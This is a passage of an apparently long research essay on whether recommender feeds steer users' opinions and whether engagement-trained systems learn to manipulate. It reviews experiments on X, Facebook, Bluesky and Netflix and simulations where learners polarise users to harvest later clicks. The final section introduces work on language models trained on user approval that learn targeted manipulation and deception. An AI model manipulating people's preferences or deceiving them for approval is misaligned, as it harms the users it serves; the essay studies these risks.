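These studies all give more weight to what people say, or what they choose in advance, than to what they do in the moment. Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more, partly because people may tell researchers what they think they ought to want. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this problem by having 20 young adults curate a news feed for an invented person. Their feeds were of higher quality than one designed to maximise engagement. But the researchers had chosen participants whose behaviour differed from what they said they wanted, and people may recommend worthier reading to others than they want for themselves.

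The sliders on X may have encouraged the same sort of idealism, since participants mostly turned up values such as caring and equality. Their settings correlated with their personal values at only 0.39 on average. Someone can care about tradition and still go to X for jokes. This weakens the inference from Epstein and colleagues' results, because a feed that doesn't match a person's personal values may still be the one they want.

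In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) trained one set of models to predict how much people "actually" wanted to read an article and another to predict how much they would "ideally" want to. In the main study, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts about news articles, then received a recommendation from ten others. Depending on the group, this was the article the models predicted they would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or one picked at random.

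When the two kinds of model gave different recommendations, 52% of people chose to read the "actual" recommendation and 40% the "ideal" one. Those who got the "actual" recommendation also enjoyed reading it more (4.02 vs. 3.52 on a seven-point scale). But people who got the "ideal" one felt more strongly that reading it had left them better off (3.91 vs. 3.20), and they would pay more for the service.

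Both kinds of recommendation beat the random article on every measure, including whether people felt better off. A system that predicts what tempts people can therefore be useful to them, particularly if the alternative is no selection. For many participants, the two recommendations were the same article, so there was no conflict. Where they differed, it isn't obvious that someone who picked a celebrity scandal over tips on personal finance, and enjoyed it more, acted against their values. Under the two-selves model they did, because the model assumes that the reflective self is always right.

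A feed based on people's stated preferences could also have drawbacks. Milli and colleagues collected roughly twenty tweets for each person and built a feed from the ten that person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. The small pool may have contained few civil tweets from political opponents, and when the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed no longer narrowed what people saw. Epstein has the same worry about feeds based on values, and told 404 Media that a world where people see only content that matches their own values would be "a very scary and dark reality".

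### Opposition or indifference?

A ranking system can work against someone's values without being designed to. For example, a system that gives heavy weight to replies might show an opponent of animal cruelty a post defending bullfighting because that person is likely to reply. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, calls this sort of mismatch "functional, not intended". The system predicts reactions as its designers meant it to, but the reactions aren't a reliable sign of what people value.

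The evidence fits a feed that ignores people's values better than one that consistently works against them. The second kind wouldn't choose tweets that users liked slightly better overall, or be roughly neutral for Republicans. The clearest conflict is over political posts. Two studies, about a year and a half apart and using different methods, found that the algorithm favoured posts that many users didn't want or that didn't fit their values. Bier's account of replies offers a plausible reason.

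Replying to an offensive post may be a way of standing up for one's values, and some people are presumably glad they did it. But participants in Milli and colleagues' study said they wanted fewer political tweets like the ones the algorithm chose, so many users probably don't want to spend their time this way.

According to Bier, the company's staff knew that angry replies were spreading ragebait before they changed how the system treated replies, so the company is harder to describe as indifferent.

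## How far do feeds change behaviour and beliefs?

X set its ranking system to increase replies, among other things, and ragebait brought in more of them. Ragebait may also have left some users angrier with the other political party, but that would have been a side effect, and there is no evidence that anyone at the company wanted it.

A feed is clearly steering people only when it changes what it was designed to change. If a feed designed to maximise clicks also changes opinions, it has influenced people, but nobody picked the posts for their effect on opinions. Such side effects still matter to the argument from dark patterns and feeds, because they show what a feed could change if someone designed it to.

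### More time and more clicks

To work out how much a ranking system adds, researchers need to know what people would do without it. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated this for Netflix from 35 days of viewing by about two million US users. Their model gives each title a number *v* for each user. This number depends on how well the title fits what the user has watched before, and it gets a bonus if Netflix recommends the title. The probability that the user watches title *j* on a given day is

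P(*j*) = exp(*v*<sub>j</sub>) / (1 + Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*v*<sub>k</sub>))

where the sum covers all of the roughly 7,000 titles and the 1 stands for watching nothing. The bonus for a given title is the same for every user, but it multiplies exp(*v*), so it does more for titles the user already likes. Suppose it triples exp(*v*) (numbers made up for illustration). Recommending a title with a value of 0.02 then adds 0.04 to the sum, while recommending one with a value of 0.001 adds only 0.002.

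Zielnicki and colleagues used the model to simulate worse recommendations. Recommending titles at random would reduce the probability that a user watches anything on Netflix on a given day by 16%, and recommending the most popular titles to everyone would reduce it by 12%. Matrix factorisation, a simpler way of predicting tastes that Netflix was using about ten years earlier, would reduce it by 4%.

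These figures come from a model, not from an experiment in which Netflix made its recommendations worse. The researchers checked the model against a five-week experiment that showed some categories of title more often, with about a million users in each of eight groups. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with what they watched. The six researchers, five of whom worked at Netflix, think the estimates are probably too low, since users would come to trust bad recommendations less.

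Even with random recommendations, 84% of the engagement would remain. People would also have watched some of the titles Netflix recommends anyway. Zielnicki and colleagues compared the chance that people watch a title Netflix recommends to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arose because Netflix picks people who are already more likely to watch the title, and the recommendation caused the other 49%. The researchers make no precise claim about whether the recommendations left viewers better off.

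Studies of social media usually compare algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds around the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, also studied the opposite change. After seven weeks, users who had switched from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on an index of engagement than users who had stayed on the chronological feed.

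Some of this engagement depends on hostile posts. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic content from some users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements.

But companies don't always get as much of people's time as they could. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 9,386 people installed a browser extension that, for some of them, re-ranked their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds to favour more constructive posts or reliable news. On average, the new rankings cut use of Facebook by 22 seconds a day and Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased use of X by 19 seconds. X's own ranking therefore didn't maximise the time these users spent there, although the differences are tiny and the extension worked only on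 computers, not phones.

### Political opinions on X

Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment in the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. Of the 4,965 people who completed it, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it, so some people in each group switched feeds and others kept the one they had.

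The table compares people who switched with people who stayed. The last column covers people who started on the algorithmic feed, and none of its differences are statistically significant.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Effect of switching on (percentage points) | Effect of switching off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
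| Prioritised issues Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Found investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The issues in the second row include inflation, immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If the index follows a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties didn't change (the estimated effect was −0.004 standard deviations).

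Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The estimate for this group is precise enough to rule out a reversal of the same size, so the two groups differ in more than whether their results were statistically significant.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. They used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common.

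People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, and following an account also adds its posts to the chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had never switched. Someone who then turned the algorithm off would still see these posts. People who had used the algorithm before the experiment had presumably followed such accounts long ago, and they didn't unfollow the accounts when the researchers moved them to the chronological feed.

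This explanation fits the data, but the researchers didn't randomise which accounts people followed. People who had chosen the chronological feed, which is not the default, may differ from other users in ways that affect how they react to an algorithm. The difference between the two groups remained after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, but the survey couldn't measure some traits, such as a wish for control. The estimates for switching the algorithm on are based on only about 1,200 people, and the effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

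Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the shift was a side effect of an algorithm that promotes whatever gets attention, which in this case happened to be more conservative. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favouring right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company. But they say that the effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, and their experiment can't show what X's staff intended.

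X's algorithm still favoured this kind of content more than a year later. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 election. A language model controlled each account, playing a person with fixed demographics and political views. The algorithmic feed showed these accounts more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed did, but not significantly more left-leaning ones. Because the accounts' views were fixed, the audit measured what X promotes but could not measure how it affects people.

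### Outrage on Bluesky

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so William Brady and colleagues built their own and knew exactly what the algorithms were optimising. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The third showed fewer posts by people who post constantly, fewer toxic posts and more constructive ones.

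According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards. People who used the engagement feed came to see others in their network as more hostile to the other party. They also became worse at judging what others thought of toxic posts. They underestimated how inappropriate others found these posts, which was not the error the researchers had predicted.

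Although the engagement feed was designed to increase engagement, it didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. Any effects on engagement may have been too small to detect with 2,000 users. Its side effects on what people saw and what they believed about others were clear. After the election, users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

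Bluesky's users lean left, and Brady's team studied them for only two months, but the results suggest that ranking by engagement doesn't by itself produce the conservative slant on X. Outrage and politics spread on both platforms, and the direction of any change in opinion probably depends on who posts and who reads.

### Feeds designed to change feelings

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues chose posts in order to change how people felt about the other party, which nobody had done in the experiments above. Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked each post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to bipartisanship. A political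 post with at least four of them counted as hostile, and about one post in ten did.

The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers did not change the feeds for the first three. After that, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, who saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. For others, it added hostile posts that matched their politics, so they saw 23% more. The 1,256 people who finished the study rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100.

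People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 points colder. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) compares a two-point change to about three years of change in the US population. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points. In surveys inside the feed, the first group also reported less anger and sadness and the second group reported more, by about four to five points out of 100, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

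According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, participants knew that the researchers would alter their feeds, but not in which direction. Even so, 74.2% said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, although every difference was in the direction of more engagement with hostile posts. The Decoder reports that people with the less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. A ranking system that rewarded engagement would then slightly favour hostile posts, with colder feelings towards the other party as a side effect.

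Stray and colleagues tried to improve feelings between the parties over a longer period, from September 2024 to February 2025. One of their five rankings moved posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity up, and insults and moral outrage down. Another added posts from 95 news organisations. Averaged over all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. An index that also covered willingness to be friends with the other side fell by 0.027 standard deviations.

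The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and the result for polarisation only just passed the usual threshold for significance. With ten independent tests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass that threshold even if the rankings have no effect. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and the effect was similar in size to what Piccardi and colleagues found. The researchers detected no change in empathy, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

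Both teams therefore changed people's feelings on purpose, but only slightly. They relied on theories about which posts make people hostile. Neither let an algorithm test posts and learn from people's reactions which ones changed their feelings most. A system optimised in that way might have larger effects, but these experiments don't show how much larger.

### Experiments that found no change in attitudes

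The largest experiments found that a chronological feed made no significant difference to polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes after three months. Guess and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). The feed did change a lot of what people saw. On both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more from moderate friends.

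Other experiments in the same project with Meta, which owns both platforms, had similar results. One removed most reshared posts from people's feeds for three months. According to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, people saw much less political news, clicked less and knew less about the news, but were no less polarised. Stray and colleagues note that showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources had no effect on polarisation either.

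Research on YouTube has mostly looked for "rabbit holes", in which recommendations lead viewers step by step to more extreme videos, and "filter bubbles", in which people see little that challenges their views. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts to separate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from viewers' own choices. Gauthier and colleagues count that study among several of YouTube and Google that found little evidence of filter bubbles. Liu and colleagues (2025) found in experiments on YouTube recommendations that short-term exposure to filter-bubble systems had limited effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues caution that results from simulated platforms may not carry over to ordinary use.

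In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) call it a misperception that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content. They say the same of the view that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarisation.

### Why the results differ

Prior exposure probably explains much of this. Meta recruited participants through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds (Tech Policy Press, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*), so the participants were already using those feeds. The experiment could therefore only measure the effect of existing users leaving the algorithm. On X, leaving the algorithm had no detectable effect on opinions either. Gauthier and colleagues add that people who stopped using Facebook completely in a 2018 experiment became less polarised. This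 fits their explanation, because quitting also cuts people off from the accounts they follow.

If the explanation is right, some of the disagreement with Budak and colleagues is about what to count as the algorithm's effect. A researcher who compares an algorithmic feed with posts from the accounts someone follows treats those accounts as the person's own choice. But if the algorithm recommended those accounts, the comparison leaves out part of its effect.

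Results also depend on which outcome is measured. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in party loyalty or hostility, much as in the Meta experiments, but they did find changes in opinions about current events and priorities, which are less settled. A study that measured only feelings about the two parties would have found no political effect from X's algorithm.

The experiments also changed feeds in different ways. Switching Facebook users to a chronological feed showed them more political posts but fewer uncivil ones, and the effects of these two changes could have cancelled each other out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the number of hostile posts, and chose participants who saw enough politics for that change to matter. X is also more political than most platforms, so its algorithm has more political posts to promote.

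Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, the academics who led the Meta project, said in NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* that they didn't know why attitudes hadn't changed, and that the three-month experiment might have been too short. Both X experiments that found effects were shorter, so a short experiment can detect some changes. But undoing the effects of years on a platform may take much longer than producing new ones.

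For part of the experiment, the algorithmic feed that Guess and colleagues tested was also not Facebook's usual one. Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the 2020 election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these changes reduced misinformation in people's feeds, and criticises Guess and colleagues for not accounting for them.

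An experiment on a few thousand users can't show what happens when everyone gets the same algorithm. If angry posts reach more people, politicians and journalists have a reason to write more of them, and those posts then appear in chronological feeds too. Milli and colleagues raise this as a limit of the Meta experiment. In their own study, participants felt worse about the other political side right after reading tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the feeling lasted.

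The table covers the main experiments, along with the Netflix estimate.

| Study | Design | Effect | What it shows about steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zielnicki and colleagues | Model of two million Netflix users, checked against an experiment | 16% less engagement with random recommendations, 12% less with popular titles | Ranking increases its target, but most viewing doesn't depend on it |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram for three months | Substantially less time spent, no significant change in attitudes | Ranking increases its target; removing it doesn't change existing users' attitudes |
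| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users, algorithm switched on or off for seven weeks | On: engagement +0.14 and conservative opinions +0.12 standard deviations. Off: no significant change | Ranking can shift opinions that nobody is known to have targeted, and the shift may outlast it |
| Brady and colleagues | 2,000 Bluesky users, three feeds for eight weeks | 37% to 80% more outrage and political content, no significant change in posting, liking or sharing | A feed can change what people see and believe about others without a detectable gain in those reactions |
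| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, hostile posts reduced or added for a week | About two points warmer or colder towards the other party, out of 100 | Someone who aims at feelings can change them a little, and most people don't notice |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of three platforms, five new rankings for up to six months | Gap in warmth between the parties 1.5 points smaller, use changed by seconds a day | Aiming at feelings for longer also has a small effect |
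| Liu and colleagues | YouTube experiments with short-term exposure | Limited effects on polarisation | Slanted recommendations don't quickly polarise people |

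## Can a system trained only on reactions learn to manipulate?

Stuart Russell claims in *Human Compatible* that click-maximising systems get more clicks by changing users' preferences so that the users become more predictable. If he is right, the ranking system could have learned to produce the political shift on X, rather than causing it as a side effect, even if nobody at the company wanted the shift.

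A feed can get more clicks from predictable users because it chooses what they see. Suppose Ann clicks on 30% of political posts and 30% of sports posts, while Ben clicks on 60% of political posts and no sports posts. Their average interest is the same, but the feed can show Ben only political posts and get twice as many clicks from him as from Ann. It would therefore get more clicks from Ann if it made her more like Ben.

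For a real feed to learn this, its recommendations would have to change people in that way, and the training process would have to credit those recommendations with the extra clicks that came later. The gain would also have to stand out from the noise and from the much easier gains of learning what Ann already likes. Russell adds that people with extreme political views are more predictable, which may or may not be true. Switching on X's algorithm raised engagement and moved opinions, but the experiment doesn't show that people used X more because their opinions had moved.

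### What counts as manipulation

In their 2023 paper on defining manipulation by AI systems, Carroll and colleagues found four elements in earlier definitions but no agreement on which are essential.

| Element | Meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person would increase the system's reward in training | The system may never act on it |
| Intent | The system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect its objective | Researchers have no agreed test for planning |
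| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | It is unclear what exactly they must be unaware of |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without the system's action | People disagree about what is better |

An incentive to change people isn't enough to make a system manipulative. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless without one. Covertness separates manipulation from two other kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if they know about it but don't accept it.

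One proposed test for intent is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The test doesn't require settling whether a machine has a mind. Suppose a feed shows someone a video because it will change their tastes. That feed would stop showing the video if it lost that effect, whereas a feed that shows it because the person is likely to click on it now would carry on.

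Ragebait on X meets some of these conditions. The weight on replies gave the ranking system an incentive to show it, most users didn't know this, and many would probably rather not have seen it. But X's published formula counts only near-term reactions, so nothing in it plans how to make the viewer angrier next week.

### A choice between one click and two

Suppose a feed will show someone two articles, one after the other, and can pick a balanced or a partisan article each time. Suppose also that seeing a partisan headline makes this person more partisan, whether or not they click on it.

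| First article | Chance of a click | Best chance of a click on the second article | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 50% | 50% (balanced) | 1.0 |
| Partisan | 40% | 70% (partisan) | 1.1 |

A policy that maximizes only the next click picks the balanced article. The partisan article gets a tenth of a click less now but leads to two tenths more later, so a policy that also counts later clicks, multiplied by a discount γ, picks it whenever 0.4 + 0.7γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, that is, when γ is above 0.5.

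The planner doesn't need any information about politics, or about why the second click became more likely. It only has to try both articles on many people and compare the total clicks. The totals would be the same if the partisan article were a chess lesson and the person came to love chess, so the planner can't distinguish from clicks alone between radicalising somebody and giving them a hobby.

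A policy that optimizes only for the next click can change people too. If the partisan article had a 55% chance of a click from the start, such a policy would show it and make the person more partisan, even though it had no incentive to cause that change.

### When short-sighted training isn't short-sighted

One apparent remedy is to reward a feed only for the next click, so that it gets no reward for changing its readers. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners trained this way optimize only for immediate reward. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. A news feed could cause one by changing its readers' interests or by driving away the readers it predicts badly.

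They call an incentive present if the shift would improve the system's performance, revealed if the learner would tend to act on it given enough training and capacity, and pursued if the learner does act on it.

In one test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns it half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. Always cooperating therefore earns more over time, but a learner that counts only the current round should defect. Ordinary learners instructed to count only the current round almost always did.

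Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to their settings. With large populations, the learners now often cooperated. The reward had not changed, and each learner's own training still ignored future rewards. But cooperating raised a learner's later scores, so learners that had been cooperating were more likely to survive selection.

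The same behavior appeared without the outer loop. Q-learning, a common method, was also set to ignore the future, and it ended up cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner earned higher rewards in rounds that followed cooperation. Because it rarely changed its move, it was usually cooperating in those rounds too, so it learned to associate cooperating with higher rewards.

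The same thing happened in a toy news recommender. Krueger and colleagues built it so that showing an article always increased interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less, so some change was inevitable. With population-based training, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately, and the readership and its interests changed faster. At the same level of accuracy, recommenders trained this way also caused more change than the others if they were more than 60% accurate, but less if they were weaker, perhaps because a recommender has to predict fairly well before it can gain accuracy by changing its readers.

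Companies also run outer loops when they retrain and tune a recommender. Carroll and colleagues warn that, even with a short-sighted recommender, these loops could favour long-term manipulative strategies that make money. In a month-long A/B test, for example, users normally stay with the same version throughout, so a version that makes them more likely to click gets the benefit and is more likely to win. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each one inherited the effects of another's behaviour. This largely removed the problem in their simple tests but did not work well in the news recommender.

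### Tampering with the user

Reinforcement learning, which YouTube and Kuaishou have used in their recommenders, can directly reward a system for users' later reactions. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) ask when such a system would have an incentive to change its users. They start with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

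Something outside the record therefore affects what each student does next. Kasirzadeh and Evans represent it as a hidden variable in a diagram of what influences what. One path runs from a recommendation to the next click, and another runs from a recommendation to the user's hidden opinions and then to later clicks. They call user tampering "learnable" if the system can increase its total reward along the second path. They say the system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, its learned policy recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. The planner in the example above meets this definition, since it would choose the balanced article if the partisan headline had no such effect.

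To see whether a learner would find such a policy, they simulated a feed that recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. Seeing articles from the opposing side raises users' chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to 75%.

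The policy the system learned for left-wing users had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly left-wing and centrist articles and identified the type of user. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on but which pushed them further left. In the second half, it collected clicks on left-wing articles. With right-wing users it did the reverse, and it showed only centrist articles to centrists, whom it couldn't polarise. It went through the same phases with types of user it had not encountered in training.

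The system recorded six numbers about each user: how many articles it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked. It had no description of left or right and no information about what anyone wanted to believe. Within the simulation, reactions were enough for the system to learn to provoke people and benefit from the result.

But a simulated user's opinions are only three click probabilities, so a system that learns the user's reactions has learned everything there is to know about those opinions. The simulation therefore can't show that a feed could do the same to a real person while knowing little of what that person cares about. Kasirzadeh and Evans also built in the effect that the system exploited. They based it on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, but Meta's experiment, which showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources,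 found no effect on polarisation.

The strategy didn't gain many extra clicks either. A crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best, got a similar number. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their learner kept settling on tampering when a safer policy would have done about as well. The result also suggests that a real feed, with far more noise and thousands of easier improvements available, might never find the strategy.

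### Measuring a change in preferences

A company that wanted to avoid changing its users' preferences would need to measure the change, preferably before launching a new recommender. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proposes a way to do this and tests it on simulated users.

The simulated users gradually come to prefer whatever they expect the feed to offer, an idea taken from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. Users with particular preferences also choose less randomly, which makes them easier to please. A recommender that planned ahead drove almost everyone's preferences into the same small region. One that considered only the next choice pushed people the same way, but less strongly.

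Carroll and colleagues then scored the items people chose by three standards: people's preferences at that moment, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
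| Plans ahead, with a penalty for changing people | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planner scored highest of the three by people's current preferences, but the choices it led them to make had slightly negative value by the preferences they started with. Ordinary engagement figures would have shown only the first score.

A real company can't look up anyone's preferences, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on records of what the simulated users had been offered and what they chose. The network inferred each user's preferences and predicted how a new recommender would change them. Its estimates ranked the planners with and without the penalty correctly but overestimated the score of the one without it, giving it a total of 8.91 over the three standards when the true figure was 6.33.

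The method depends on an assumption about how preferences turn into choices. Because of the gap Gorman and Armstrong identified between behaviour and values, someone has to supply that assumption before the network can infer anything. The choice of baseline is also debatable. People's preferences change for good reasons, so their starting preferences are a poor standard over a long period, and a random feed is an odd substitute for life without a recommender. Carroll and colleagues mention a chronological feed, a competitor's feed and no platform at all as alternatives, and the choice could decide whether a change counts as harmful.

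The planner changed users' preferences without having to infer them. It based each offer on a record of past offers and users' choices. The simulation did reward it with a score based on users' current preferences, whereas a real feed would have to use clicks or viewing time. Inferring what people had wanted, and what they would otherwise have come to want, was necessary only to detect and prevent the change.

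None of these simulated users tries to resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who do, by becoming less likely to click whenever their opinions have moved too far from where they began. If the recommendations are far enough from their original views, their clicking falls towards zero and the feed stops affecting them directly, though friends who still click can pass on its influence. A feed that planned ahead would have less to gain from changing such people, because they would leave. But the model assumes that people notice the change and remember what they used to think.

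### Is it worse for a system to know biases or values?

If a system can learn to manipulate from reactions, it would be useful to know which information makes it more dangerous. Gorman and Armstrong used their toy video recommender to compare systems that started with different information about the user. One had information about the user's tastes, and another about the user's weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. Others had both or neither. All except the one with both learned more from which videos the user finished.

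Information about a user's tastes and weaknesses was equally useful for getting videos watched, but not equally good for the user. The system that started with information about tastes did the least harm at first, then did more as it learned the user's weaknesses. The system that started with information about weaknesses exploited them as much as it could, then did less harm as it learned what the user enjoyed. Both moved towards the result of the system that started with full information, which left users worse off than if they had done something else. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that, whatever an AI's power, information about people's irrationalities makes it more dangerous than information about their values does. They argue that a system with information only about values has to offer people something they want, while one with information only about irrationalities has to exploit them.

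These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The two kinds of knowledge are equally useful because the formula treats tastes and weaknesses identically. Knowing tastes is better for the user because the model assigns value only to a match with tastes. The value of a video is 10 − 100Δ<sub>R</sub>², where Δ<sub>R</sub> is its distance from the user's tastes, so watching becomes a net loss once that distance exceeds about 0.32. This threshold is arbitrary. If the 10 were 20, the system that knew everything would have left users better off with the same recommendations, though knowing tastes would still have been safer than knowing weaknesses.

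A different assumption could reverse even that order. In the model, people are always more likely to finish a video that is closer to their tastes, so a system can use information about their tastes only to please them. But a feed that favours replies can also use information about people's values to provoke them, as with the post defending bullfighting. If a system is rewarded for provoking outrage, information about someone's values may be more dangerous than information about their weakness for cliffhangers.

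Knowledge of people's irrationalities also has good uses, since a system that infers values from behaviour needs some idea of the mistakes people make. Gorman and Armstrong advise teaching a system values directly, so that it doesn't have to learn the mistakes first.

### Do deployed feeds do this?

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations that researchers designed so that a feed could gain by changing people. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which the planner would act on its incentive to do so, and that real settings won't always have this property. They add that nobody has measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

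In experiments on real feeds, Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed opinions, and YouTube's engineers have rewarded a recommender for several hours of later viewing. But to support Russell's claim, a study would have to show that a single system passed up immediate engagement for items that changed people, and that it did so because the change increased later engagement. No public study of a deployed feed has shown both.

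Even if a recommender did give up clicks now to get more later, it might not be manipulating anyone. If it introduces someone to a channel they have never heard of, it may lose a click today and gain twenty next month by changing only what the person knows about, not what they like.

The lack of evidence that recommenders manipulate people is only weak evidence that they don't, because the companies hold the data. Carroll and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely get access to recommenders, and that a company that found manipulation in its own system would have good reason not to publish it. Platforms have had to push clickbait and angry posts down by hand, which Carroll and colleagues see as a hint that real systems learn to manipulate. But this suggests only that ranking systems exploit people's existing reactions, not that they plan to change them.

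So Russell's mechanism is possible, and short-sighted training doesn't reliably rule it out, but his claim that feeds already work this way goes beyond the evidence.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbot companies also collect reactions, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get more approval from users simulated by other language models. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, selected those with especially good or bad ratings, and trained the model on them.

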